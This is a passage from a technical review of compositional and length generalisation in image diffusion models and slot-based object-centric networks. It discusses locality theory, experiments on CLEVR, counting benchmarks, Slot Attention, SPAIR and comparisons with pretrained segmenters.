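Here $x$ is the noisy image, $x_0$ is the clean one and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the noise at step $t$. Suppose a pixel is 0 in half of the training images and 1 in the other half, and its noisy value is 0.7 with $\sigma_t = 0.3$. The best estimate of its clean value from this pixel alone is 0.90. The score is therefore (0.90 − 0.70)/0.09, or about 2.2, which pushes the pixel towards white. If the model also receives a condition $c$, the density becomes $p_t(x \mid c)$.

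The usual convolutional network for generating images is the U-Net. Its first half shrinks the feature maps in stages and its second half enlarges them, with direct connections carrying fine detail from the first half to the second. The coarse stages can extend the receptive field over the entire image. Many U-Nets also contain self-attention layers, so they are not purely convolutional.

### New images from old patches

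A diffusion model that learned the ideal score could only copy its training images. With a finite training set, the density of noisy images is a sum of Gaussian bumps, one per training image. The score pulls a noisy image towards all the training images, but most strongly towards the closest. That pull grows as the noisy image gets closer, until the model reproduces the training image exactly. An ideal model trained on images of single digits would therefore never generate an image with two.

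Real models generate new images, so they must depart from the ideal score. Kamb and Ganguli calculated the best approximation to that score for a denoiser that is local, equivariant or both.

| Constraint on the denoiser | What it can generate |
|---|---|
| None | Exact copies of training images |
| Equivariance | Shifted copies of training images |
| Locality | Mixtures of patches from different images, each patch at its original location |
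| Both | Mixtures of patches from any image and any location |

Suppose every training image has one centred digit. A model that is only equivariant can generate that digit in a new place, and a model that is only local can generate new shapes in the original place. Generating two digits in new places requires both properties, much as in the theorem about image completion on larger canvases.

Kamb and Ganguli prove that, once generation has converged, every pixel equals the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. Their simplest example has 3 × 3 patches and two training images, one all black and one all white. Each generated pixel must have the majority colour of its own 3 × 3 patch. A 4 × 4 white square with its four corners removed satisfies this rule on a black background, because even for its edge pixels, five of the nine pixels in the patch are white.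 Any number of these blobs also satisfies the rule if there is enough space between them, although neither training image contains one.

The same freedom causes errors when the number of parts matters. Kamb and Ganguli's networks generated trousers with three legs and shirts with three arms, and their theory reproduced these mistakes. In the late stages of generation, each pixel depended on a patch less than about five pixels wide, so the networks could not coordinate distant parts of a garment.

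To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same initial noise to their formula and to trained convolutional networks and compared the images. The median $r^2$, the share of variance explained, was between 0.89 and 0.96 on digits, clothing, small photographs and faces. They had to calibrate the patch size at each stage of generation, but otherwise the formula needed no training. For a U-Net with attention, the formula's median $r^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a theory in which the model copies its training images.

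However, a network that follows local rules won't necessarily draw whole objects. When Kamb and Ganguli trained networks on MNIST with circular padding, which prevents them from using the image border to determine position, the outputs looked more like textures and less like separate digits. A purely local and equivariant generator may therefore fill a larger canvas with plausible strokes without drawing digits that can be counted.

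### More objects at chosen locations

Kamb and Ganguli's theory has no condition that could ask for a particular set of objects. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, added one. The images come from CLEVR, a generator of computer-rendered scenes with simple solid objects. Each was 128 pixels wide, and there were 500,000 training images for each number of objects. Bradley trained the same U-Net with three kinds of location condition:

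- a 16 × 16 grid that marks the locations of all the objects
- the same grid with only one randomly chosen object marked
- a list of coordinates for all the objects, with ten slots, in which each object goes into a random slot

At test time, Bradley specified up to 12 locations. Training objects had appeared all over the scene, so the locations were familiar and only the number of objects and the crowding were new. This makes it a cleaner test of the effect of object number than ZSMM.

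| Training images | Grid marking all objects | Grid marking one object | List of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 object | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1–3 objects | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 1–5 objects | 10 | 3 | 6 |

The table gives the largest number $K$ up to which a model "sometimes succeeds", meaning that for every number up to $K$, at least half of the images contained the requested number of objects and at least 90% were missing no more than two. Bradley generated 1,024 images for each setting and counted the objects with a ResNet-18 classifier that was 99.74% accurate.

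This measure is intentionally generous, and the detailed counts change how some entries should be read. With seven marked locations, the successful model drew exactly seven objects in 79% of images, so its result is solid. When given two locations, the model trained with one marked object drew one, two or three objects in 33%, 38% and 29% of images. That is close to the equal mix in its training set, so its limit of 2 is not evidence that it responded to the second location. When given six locations, the list model trained on 1–5 objects drew six or more in only 40% of images. By the stated criterion its limit should be at most 5, which means it did not generalise beyond its training range. The limits of 10 may be too low, because the classifier had learned to count only up to 10.

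The networks in each row had the same design and training images, so the form of the condition, not convolution, explains why one model reached seven objects and another stopped at three.

The first row addresses nearly the same question as ZSMM. After training on single objects, the standard U-Net always drew exactly one object, even when the grid was empty. It had evidently learned that every image contains one object, which is the rule an ideal learner would use in image completion. This is clearer evidence than the ZSMM scores that a trained convolutional network follows that rule. Adding images with two objects to the training set was enough to stop the network from following it. A model trained on one or two objects, with all of them marked, drew up to five.

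Bradley suggests that training on more objects helps because the model can learn clusters as well as single objects. It could then draw twelve objects as four clusters of three. This would be useful in crowded scenes, where neighbouring objects overlap or cast shadows on one another.

Models also generalised somewhat in another experiment, where the condition gave the number of objects of each colour but not their locations. A model trained on 1–5 objects succeeded with up to seven colours, and one trained on 1–3 succeeded with up to four. Bradley counted the objects by eye in 64 images per setting and required only a quarter of the images to be correct, so these limits aren't comparable with those in the table.

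### Why local scores compose

Suppose a scene has two objects far apart. Call the pixels around the first object $M_1$, those around the second $M_2$ and the remaining pixels $M_0$. If the three regions are independent once the locations are fixed, the density is a product:

$$p(x \mid c_1, c_2) = p(x_{M_1} \mid c_1)\; p(x_{M_2} \mid c_2)\; p(x_{M_0} \mid \varnothing).$$

The conditions $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two locations, and $\varnothing$ means no condition applies. Bradley calls a distribution a conditional projective composition if it factorises like this for every set of conditions, with a non-overlapping region for each condition.

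The second definition concerns the score. A local conditional score at pixel $i$ depends only on a subset $N_i$ of the pixels and a subset $L_i$ of the conditions:

$$s^t[x \mid c](i) = \nabla \log p^t\big[x_{N_i} \mid c_{L_i}\big](i).$$

Bradley proves that the two descriptions are equivalent if the subsets match the regions, so that a pixel in $M_1$ depends only on the other pixels in $M_1$ and on $c_1$.

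The logarithm of the product is a sum of three terms. The score at a pixel in $M_1$ is the derivative of this sum with respect to that pixel. The terms for $M_2$ and $M_0$ don't contain the pixel, so their derivatives are zero. Only the term for $M_1$ and $c_1$ contributes, so the score is local. This holds at every noise level because adding independent noise to each pixel leaves the regions independent.

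For the other direction, if the score at each pixel in $M_1$ doesn't depend on any pixel in $M_2$, the mixed second derivative of the log-density with respect to one pixel from each region is zero. The log-density is then a sum of separate functions of the two regions, so the density is a product of such functions.

For length generalisation, this means that another object changes the score only in its own region. The score for many objects is then the score with no conditions plus one correction for each object:

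$$s(x \mid c_1, \dots, c_K) = s(x \mid \varnothing) + \sum_{j=1}^{K}\big[s(x \mid c_j) - s(x \mid \varnothing)\big].$$

Earlier research had used sums like this to combine the scores of several models and generate images with more objects. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, studied when such sums are correct. The CLEVR experiments test whether a single network learns the structure by itself.

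Real scenes fit the definition only approximately. Each cell of the location grid is 8 pixels wide, so objects in neighbouring cells can easily overlap. Bradley also proves a version of the result for regions that are nearly independent. The total KL divergence is at most the sum of the regions' individual errors, which shrink as noise increases. A model could therefore determine the number and locations of objects early, while the noise is high, and add shadows and overlaps later.

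The theory describes the correct score but doesn't describe what a network will learn. Many rules fit images with one to three objects, and only some of them extend to images with seven. The theory also doesn't require equivariance.

### Measuring and enforcing locality

Bradley measured two kinds of locality in the models trained on 1–3 objects, conditioning them on four locations. For pixel locality, Bradley used the size of the derivative to measure how strongly each noisy input pixel affects the prediction at one chosen pixel. For conditional locality, Bradley removed one location from the condition at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed at each of the four places. The measure is the share of the total change that each location causes at its own place. It equals 1 if objects don't affect one another, and 0.25 if all four locations matter equally everywhere.

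| Model | Pixel locality | Conditional locality at high noise | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid marking all objects | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| Grid marking one object | Yes | No | 2 |
| List of coordinates | No | No | 3 |

At low noise, all three models mostly denoised each pixel using its neighbours rather than the condition. They differed at high noise, when the layout of the scene takes shape. Across a wider set of models, each measured at three points in training, conditional locality and length generalisation rose together.

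This correlation doesn't show that low conditional locality causes the failure. A model that ignores two of its four locations will draw too few objects, and removing those locations will also change little in the corresponding parts of the image. Low conditional locality may therefore be another symptom of the failure.

The stronger evidence comes from an intervention in which Bradley took the failing model, where only one object was marked, and made it denoise overlapping patches 40 pixels wide. The network received only the part of the location grid inside each patch, plus the patch's position in the image, and Bradley kept only the central 8 × 8 cell of each result. The training images were the same as before, and still only one object was marked.

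The limit rose from 2 to 9 after training on 1–3 objects, and from 3 to 10 after training on 1–5. With the list of coordinates, the same change raised the limit from 3 to 9. Even after training on single objects, the local model with a grid reached a limit of 5, although some objects merged. Some test locations are less than 20 pixels apart, so one patch can contain several objects, which never happened during single-object training.

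Bradley also ran the local code with patches as large as the image, and the failure returned. This control suggests that the small patches, rather than some other feature of the new training procedure, had prevented the failure.

The local models were imprecise. When asked for nine objects, the grid version drew exactly nine in 34% of images and ten in 31%. One likely reason is that training patches without a marked location could still contain an object, so the model learned to sometimes add objects that were not requested. The list version drew nine or more in only 43% of images, which does not meet the criterion for its published limit of 9. It also often put objects in the wrong places, even with three or fewer. Still, it could draw at least 12 objects, while the standard list model struggled to produce more than three.

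Enforced locality therefore causes much better length generalisation in this setting. The intervention restricted pixels and conditions together, so it doesn't show how much each restriction contributed. The model with one marked object already had pixel locality but still failed, which suggests that the restriction on conditions mattered more there. A network that receives the entire noisy image but only nearby locations would test this directly. The successful grid model may also rely on something besides locality.

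The local model received each patch's absolute position, so it was not equivariant. It generalised to new numbers of objects, but nothing in its design ensured that it would generalise to new positions. ZSMM with centred training digits requires both kinds of generalisation.

### Large text-to-image models

The evidence is much weaker for large text-to-image models. Bradley examined SDXL, a widely used model whose U-Net includes attention, using a prompt for a dog, a horse and a cat, in that order from left to right. Nearby pixels mattered most, particularly at low noise, but each word had almost the same influence at different places in the image. SDXL also rarely put all three animals in the requested positions.

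A word such as "watercolour" is unlikely to affect only one region of an image, so Bradley looked for separation inside the network, where different concepts might affect different internal features. If they did, the average changes that two concepts cause at the highest noise level would be at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0. The measured similarity was 0.41–0.47 between concepts of the same category, such as two animals, and 0.27–0.33 between concepts of different categories. The ratio of same-category to cross-category similarity was 1.4–1.6 inside the network, compared with 1.42 for the pixels of the finished images.

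That is weak support at best. The similarity between categories is well above 0, the ratio overlaps with the one for pixels, and even perfect right angles would be necessary but not sufficient for the structure in the theory. SDXL's training data are also undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell which prompts are new to it. Bradley describes these experiments as only suggestive. They concern new combinations of concepts and don't test whether the model can draw more objects than its training images contained.

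### Does locality come from convolution?

Kamb and Ganguli trace locality to the limited receptive fields of convolutional networks. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that it comes from the training images. Their main evidence is that the best linear denoiser, which has no convolutional structure, shows a similar locality. For images with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, this denoiser is the Wiener filter:

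$$\hat{x}_0 = \Sigma\,(\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} x.$$

When two pixels each have variance 1 and noise of variance 1, the best linear estimate of the first depends on their correlation. If they are uncorrelated, the estimate is 0.5 times the first pixel's noisy value, and the second pixel has no influence. If their correlation is 0.8, the first pixel's noisy value gets a weight of 0.40 and the second's gets 0.24. In most photographs, nearby pixels are strongly correlated and distant ones are not, so a good denoiser relies on nearby pixels whatever its architecture.

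Which pixels a network uses to predict a given pixel depends on the training data. Lukoianov and colleagues found that on the varied photographs of CIFAR-10, the prediction for a pixel depended on the pixels near it. On centred faces, the prediction for a pixel in one eye also depended on the other eye. When they added a W-shaped correlation between pixels to the training images, the area the network relied on changed too. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* also explains new images by local denoising, and notes that models with different designs tend to produce similar images when trained on the same data.

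Some of Kamb and Ganguli's results fit this view. Their U-Net behaved like a local and nearly equivariant denoiser on digits, clothing and photographs. On faces, a local theory in which every patch stays at its original location described the U-Net better. The architecture allowed both behaviours, and position was useful on faces because their eyes and mouths were in similar places.

The objection implies that, for length generalisation, the choice of training images matters as much as the choice of network. In images with one centred object, the parts of the object are strongly correlated with each other and with its position. When scenes contain several nearly independent objects, a denoiser does better by treating them separately. Bradley's measurements are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, a network with the same architecture depended on large areas of the image at high noise, whereas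 two of the three CLEVR models depended on small ones.

Data statistics can't be the whole explanation either. The standard and local versions of Bradley's model were trained on the same images and labels, but only the local one drew nine objects. The standard models all had the same images and architecture, but only one of them drew seven. Lukoianov and colleagues address which pixels a prediction depends on, while Bradley's results depend largely on which conditions it uses. Bradley doesn't take a side on where locality comes from, and thinks data and architecture probably both contribute.

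### Asking only for a number

Bradley's successful model received a location for every object, so it never had to count. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, gave their models only the number of objects. Their Visual Generative Lab trains diffusion models from scratch on simple drawings in which one property varies at a time. For counting, they trained the models on images of 2 to 7 small circles on a 64 × 64 canvas, then tested them on 0, 1, 8 and 9 circles.

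They compared several designs, with three training runs each. Only an exact match counted as correct.

| Model | Accuracy on 0, 1, 8 and 9 circles |
|---|---|
| Transformer, with the number as an extra token | 52.5 ± 34.5% |
| The same, with the number adjusting every layer | 72.5 ± 3.3% |
| Larger transformer, about 306 million parameters | 72.1 ± 22.0% |
| Transformer with another training objective (flow matching) | 24.2 ± 1.4% |
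| U-Net | 79.6 ± 4.7% |

The U-Net and the first transformer both have about 22 million parameters and were almost perfect on the trained counts. The U-Net did best on the new counts, but its lead can't be credited to convolution alone. It adds the number of objects to the features of every block, whereas the first transformer receives the number only at the input. Letting the number adjust every layer of the transformer closed about three quarters of the gap, although this also added 11 million parameters. The U-Net may also include attention, since its design follows a 2020 diffusion model that did.

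The results also varied between runs. One of the first transformer's three runs failed on every new count except 0, which lowered that model's average. With so few runs, the U-Net's advantage over the better transformers could be partly due to chance.

The 79.6% accuracy is also an average over four counts. Zero and one are below the training range, and only eight and nine are above it. The model could reach that average with perfect scores on three counts and about 18% on the fourth.

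The U-Net's 79.6% requires some coordination across the canvas, which a strictly local denoiser can't provide. Sethi and colleagues placed each circle on one of the 16 sites of a lattice with a spacing of 16 pixels. If a network filled each site independently, with a probability of one half when asked for eight circles, it would draw exactly eight only 20% of the time. With the right probability for each count, it would average 44% over the four tests. Locality helps in Bradley's experiments, but it can become an obstacle when a condition specifies only a number.

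The tidy layout probably made the task easier. In other experiments, Sethi and colleagues placed larger circles at random positions and trained the transformer for a third as many passes through the data. It got the count right only 54.7% of the time for trained counts and 14.6% for new ones. Enlarging the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not help.

The U-Net was good at drawing new numbers of objects but poor at drawing new sizes and angles. On circles larger or smaller than in training, it scored 21.2%, compared with 51.5% for the first transformer. On arrows at new angles, it scored 11.2%, compared with the transformer's 68.0%. A rule that always draws the nearest trained angle would also score 11.2%.

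The runs differed even more on angles. Sethi and colleagues trained the transformer ten times on the same data. On new angles, four runs had an average error below 2°, three had errors of 8° to 15°, and three had errors above 40°. All ten performed almost identically on the trained angles, so it would have been impossible to tell from their accuracy there which ones would generalise.

The transformer also had difficulty with new positions. It learned to place a circle at requested coordinates within 18 pixels of the centre, horizontally and vertically, but its accuracy was 29.7 ± 16.8% for positions at least 4 pixels outside this square. Accuracy fell from 49% at 4.6 pixels outside to 11% at 5.8, and the circles tended to be too close to the centre. Equivariance offers little direct help with such a task, even in a convolutional network, because the requested position is given as a pair of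 numbers that do not change when the noisy image is shifted. The network has to learn how those numbers correspond to places on the canvas.

Sethi and colleagues also prompted eight existing text-to-image models to generate 1 to 10 red circles on a white background. The most accurate, FLUX.2 klein, produced the right number in 58% of images.

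## Models that represent each object separately

The convolutional networks in the earlier tests store an image as feature maps that don't indicate which features belong to which object. An object-centric model divides these features among several vectors, ideally one per object. If the division works, adding a fourth object to an image fills a fourth vector and leaves the other three unchanged. A readout can then process each vector with the same weights and never receives a mixture of two objects.

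### How Slot Attention divides an image

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the method that most later models build on. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, and the model adds a position code to each one. It then draws $K$ vectors, called slots, from one shared Gaussian distribution and refines them in three rounds. In each round, it computes a matching score $m_{ik}$ between every location $i$ and every slot $k$, and converts the scores into shares:

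$$a_{ik} = \frac{\exp(m_{ik})}{\sum_l \exp(m_{il})}.$$

The shares at each location add up to 1, so one slot's share can grow only if another's shrinks. This is the sense in which slots compete. (In ordinary attention the weights add up to 1 over the image instead, which is why extra objects dilute one another in Che and colleagues' analysis of counting.) Each slot then receives the average of the features $v_i$, weighted by its shares, and a small recurrent network uses this average to update the slot:

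$$u_k = \frac{\sum_i a_{ik} v_i}{\sum_i a_{ik}}.$$

The table shows the shares at a single location.

| Slots | Matching scores | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2, 0 | 88%, 12% |
| A, B and a spare slot that matches poorly | 2, 0, 0 | 79%, 11%, 11% |
| A, B and a spare slot that resembles A | 2, 0, 2 | 47%, 6%, 47% |

A spare slot does little harm in the second case. In the third, it takes half of the location from slot A, and if this happens across a whole object, the two slots share that object.

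A decoder turns each slot separately into a full-size picture and a mask, using the same weights for every slot. The masks add up to 1 at each pixel and set how much each picture contributes to the combined image. Training minimises the squared error between that image and the input and uses no labels or outlines, so the model has no definition of an object. Locatello and colleagues point out that it could just as well group pixels by colour or region. In rare runs on one dataset, it cut the images into stripes.

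The model draws every slot's starting value from the same distribution and uses the same weights for all slots, so the experimenter can add more slots at test time without retraining. This isn't possible if the model learns a separate starting value for each slot.

The position codes are absolute, so the model is not translation equivariant, even though its encoder is convolutional. Leaving out the position codes made the segmentation much worse. A Slot Attention model trained only on centred objects might therefore fail on objects elsewhere on the canvas, as the AttnCNP did, but Locatello and colleagues did not test this.

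### More objects and more slots

Locatello and colleagues trained the model with seven slots on CLEVR scenes of three to six objects, then tested it with 11 slots on scenes of up to ten. They scored it with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which checks whether each pair of pixels is grouped the same way, together or apart, in the model's masks and the true outlines. Random grouping scores 0 on average and perfect grouping scores 1. They excluded background pixels from the score.

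Slot Attention scored 0.988 on segmentation when images had numbers of objects seen in training. A version that replaced the attention with fully connected layers scored 0.604. Locatello and colleagues published the results for up to ten objects only as a graph, and describe the segmentation as still strong. Extra rounds of attention at test time improved the scores, especially in scenes with more objects. In a second task, listing each object's properties and position, precision fell gradually as the number of objects rose from six to ten.

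This test is easier than ZSMM because the objects appear in familiar positions and every training image contains several objects. Training on several objects encourages the model to separate them. If it were trained on single objects, it could use its slots for parts of an object instead.

*Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention* (Krimmel, Achterhold and Stueckler, 2024) found that extra slots can cause errors. On CLEVR, the standard model's segmentation got worse with more than nine slots. They attribute this to the weighted average used to update each slot. If one slot has a full share of 800 locations and another has a 1% share of 800 other locations with identical features, both receive the same average, so the update doesn't reflect how little the second slot holds. Dividing the weighted sum by the total number of locations instead, 16,384 in their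 CLEVR images, makes the first update 100 times as large as the second. The choice resembles the one between average and sum pooling in counting, where only the sum retains the amount.

Krimmel and colleagues also tried a form of batch normalisation, which scales the sum with statistics learned in training. They trained models on MOVi-C, computer-generated scenes with realistic textured objects, and tested them with 24 slots on similar scenes containing 11 to 23 objects. The table gives the ARI.

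| Most objects in training | Slots in training | Standard average | Batch-normalised sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 0.647 | 0.725 |
| 6 | 11 | 0.640 | 0.711 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.741 | 0.809 |

Surprisingly, the models trained with seven slots on images of at most six objects did best. The number of training objects seems to have hardly mattered (first two rows), while having fewer slots clearly helped (last two rows). Krimmel and colleagues suggest that empty slots during training weaken the pressure to use one slot per object.

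On CLEVR, two of the five runs with each new normalisation divided the image into regions instead of objects, and Krimmel and colleagues left those runs out of their averages. The MOVi-C models also received features from a pretrained vision transformer, so their results provide little evidence about convolution. Even with the better normalisations, segmentation on CLEVR got worse as scenes became more crowded.

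### Comparison with models without slots

In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021) compared four object-centric models, including Slot Attention, with variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress the whole image into one vector. They tested three hypotheses: that learning to separate objects helps with later tasks, that an unusual object doesn't affect the representations of the other objects, and that object-centric models withstand changes to the whole scene.

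They trained 250 models on five datasets: CLEVR, flat coloured shapes, Tetris-like pieces, stacked blocks and 3D scenes resembling furnished rooms. The first two hypotheses mostly held. Small readouts could usually predict objects' properties from the slots, and giving one object a new colour, shape or texture barely affected predictions about the others.

Only CLEVR provided a test with more objects than in training. Segmentation became only slightly worse, about as much as when a grey square hid part of the scene, but image reconstruction error rose for all models, and more for the VAEs. Even so, Dittadi and colleagues note that VAEs may generalise "relatively well" to new numbers of objects, though not nearly as well as some object-centric models.

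Property prediction declined more. Readouts trained on the original images generally became less accurate across all the changes to whole scenes (added objects, cropping and hidden areas). Retraining them on the changed images helped only slightly, so the slots had probably lost information. A model can therefore separate additional objects and still describe them poorly.

In this task, the VAEs are also limited by their readout, which produces the properties of all objects at once, in a fixed number of lists, and so can't describe more objects than it has lists. A slot model applies the same readout to every slot, so it can describe more objects if the experimenter adds slots. Part of its advantage therefore comes from the readout, as in counting. The comparison also leaves out networks that keep a full feature map and apply a readout at each location, which would be a stronger alternative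 to slots than the VAEs.

### Convolution with object variables

*Spatially Invariant Unsupervised Object Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Crawford and Pineau, 2019) introduced SPAIR (Spatially Invariant Attend, Infer, Repeat), which keeps the convolutional grid and attaches an object to each cell. SPAIR builds on AIR (Attend, Infer, Repeat), a 2016 model by Eslami and colleagues. AIR's recurrent network processes the whole image and describes one object per step until it predicts that none remain. It has to learn which object to describe at each step, which becomes difficult when there are many. In their original experiments, Eslami and colleagues assumed at most three objects per image.

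In SPAIR, a convolutional network produces features for each cell in a grid over the image. The model uses these features to predict whether the cell has an object, along with the object's position, size and depth. It then crops that part of the image and encodes the object's appearance. A decoder draws all the objects back into one image, and training rewards accurate reconstructions that use few objects.

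The position is relative to the cell. If cells are $c$ pixels high, an object in row $i$ has its centre at

$$y = (i + \tilde{y})\,c,$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the predicted offset. With 12-pixel cells, an offset of 0.25 in row 2 gives a centre at pixel 27, and the same offset in row 3 gives 39. Moving an object by exactly one cell therefore requires no new values, only the same values in the next cell. Crawford and Pineau call this spatial invariance, but it is equivariance to shifts by whole cells, apart from edge effects.

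SPAIR processes the cells in order, and each prediction also depends on objects already found in neighbouring cells. Performance was much worse without these connections, perhaps because several cells detected the same object, so it was counted more than once.

Crawford and Pineau first compared SPAIR with AIR on 48 × 48 images containing one to nine small MNIST digits. SPAIR was far better at locating the digits when there were many, even though AIR received the true number of digits. Each model was trained and tested on images with the same number of digits, so the experiment shows that SPAIR can learn from crowded images but doesn't compare how well the two models generalise to more objects.

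A second experiment tested generalisation in SPAIR only. Each model trained on 48 × 48 crops from 84 × 84 images with 1–5, 6–10 or 11–15 digits, and was then tested on full images with up to 20. Accuracy fell gradually as the number of digits grew, even well beyond the training range. The models trained on 6–10 and 11–15 digits performed almost identically, while the one trained on 1–5 did worse on images with many digits.

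The crops make this one of the closest object-centric counterparts to ZSMM. A crop covers about a third of the full image, so crops from images with 1–5 digits contain about one digit on average, though some contain several. Crawford and Pineau suggest that the model trained on these crops did worse because few of them contained densely packed digits. If the digits were again 14 pixels wide, the boxes around 20 of them would cover 56% of the canvas without overlap, compared with 14% for five. Adding digits while enlarging the canvas in proportion would show whether the number of digits matters apart from crowding. This version of SPAIR also allows only one object per cell, which limits how many objects it can represent in dense scenes.

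Representing objects separately also helped with a later task. In a simplified version of the card game SET, a readout had to decide whether seven pictured cards contained a valid combination. It was right 57.9% of the time with SPAIR's objects, 57.7% with the true boxes, and 50.1% with features from an ordinary convolutional network, no better than guessing. SPAIR found the cards well enough, but the reasoning remained difficult even with the true boxes. *Exploiting Spatial Invariance for Scalable Unsupervised Object Tracking* (Crawford and Pineau, 2020) extended the approach to video, where it again generalised well to larger scenes with more objects.

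### Whether slots are necessary

Slot models still usually need a preset number of slots, although newer designs such as *QASA* (2026) adapt the number to the image. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) poses a more basic challenge, arguing that pretrained segmentation models have largely solved the problem of separating objects. It compares slot models with two segmenters, HQES and SAM, on MOVi-C and the more crowded MOVi-E. The second measure in the table is the average overlap between each true object and its best-fitting mask.

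| Model | ARI, 3–10 objects | Overlap, 3–10 objects | ARI, 11–23 objects | Overlap, 11–23 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Dinosaur (slots) | 0.733 | 0.442 | 0.711 | 0.299 |
| HQES | 0.793 | 0.654 | 0.872 | 0.638 |
| SAM | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.847 | 0.697 |

FT-Dinosaur's masks fit much worse in the crowded scenes, while the segmenters' masks fit almost as well as before. This is strong evidence that segmenters are the better practical choice for such scenes. However, slot models learn to separate objects without example masks, whereas the segmenters learned from large collections of varied photographs with them, so the segmenters' results aren't evidence of generalisation from few objects to many.

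Rubinstein and colleagues still encode each object separately, after cutting it out of the image with its mask. This turns an image of many objects into several images of one object each, so a classifier that can handle only single objects never receives two at once. Choosing which mask contains the relevant object remains difficult, but that choice is unnecessary when the task is to list all the objects.

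In *Lost in the Slots*, Dev, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) criticise the contents of slots as well as their masks. They connected image features to language models and tested the combined systems on questions about photographs. The grid of features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer, consistently scored higher than slots built from the same kind of features. With one language model, the grid scored 1,661 on the general benchmark MME. FT-Dinosaur scored 1,436 with seven slots and 1,453 with 144, so having too few slots was not the main problem.

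As a control, Dev and colleagues kept the seven masks but replaced each slot with the average of the DINOv2 features inside its mask. The MME score rose to 1,614, which closes about four fifths of the gap. Much of the information missing on MME therefore seems to be lost when the model encodes a slot, rather than when it groups the pixels. On POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't there, the same change closed only about a seventh of the gap.

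The results favour slots more when training data or computing power is limited. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about objects with new combinations of familiar properties. On a textured version of CLEVR with a moderately varied training set, a small readout answered 71.1% correctly from seven slots and 58.8% from 256 grid features. A larger readout answered 73.3% correctly from slots and 70.3% from the grid, and with the most varied training set it did better with the grid. *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2025) found that an object-centric method helped in complex simulated robotics scenes where models with a single representation of the whole scene tended to fail.

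These comparisons mostly concern new appearances, combinations and scenes. In Kapl and colleagues' benchmark, for example, both training and test scenes contain three to six objects. They cite earlier work in which a robot-control agent with object-centric representations handled more objects than in training, but that doesn't show that slots in particular are necessary. A direct test would be to train a slot model and a per-location readout on the same convolutional features, using images with one to three objects, and compare them on images with six or more. Running the test both with density held constant and with density increasing as objects are added would also show whether slots help with number or mainly with crowding.
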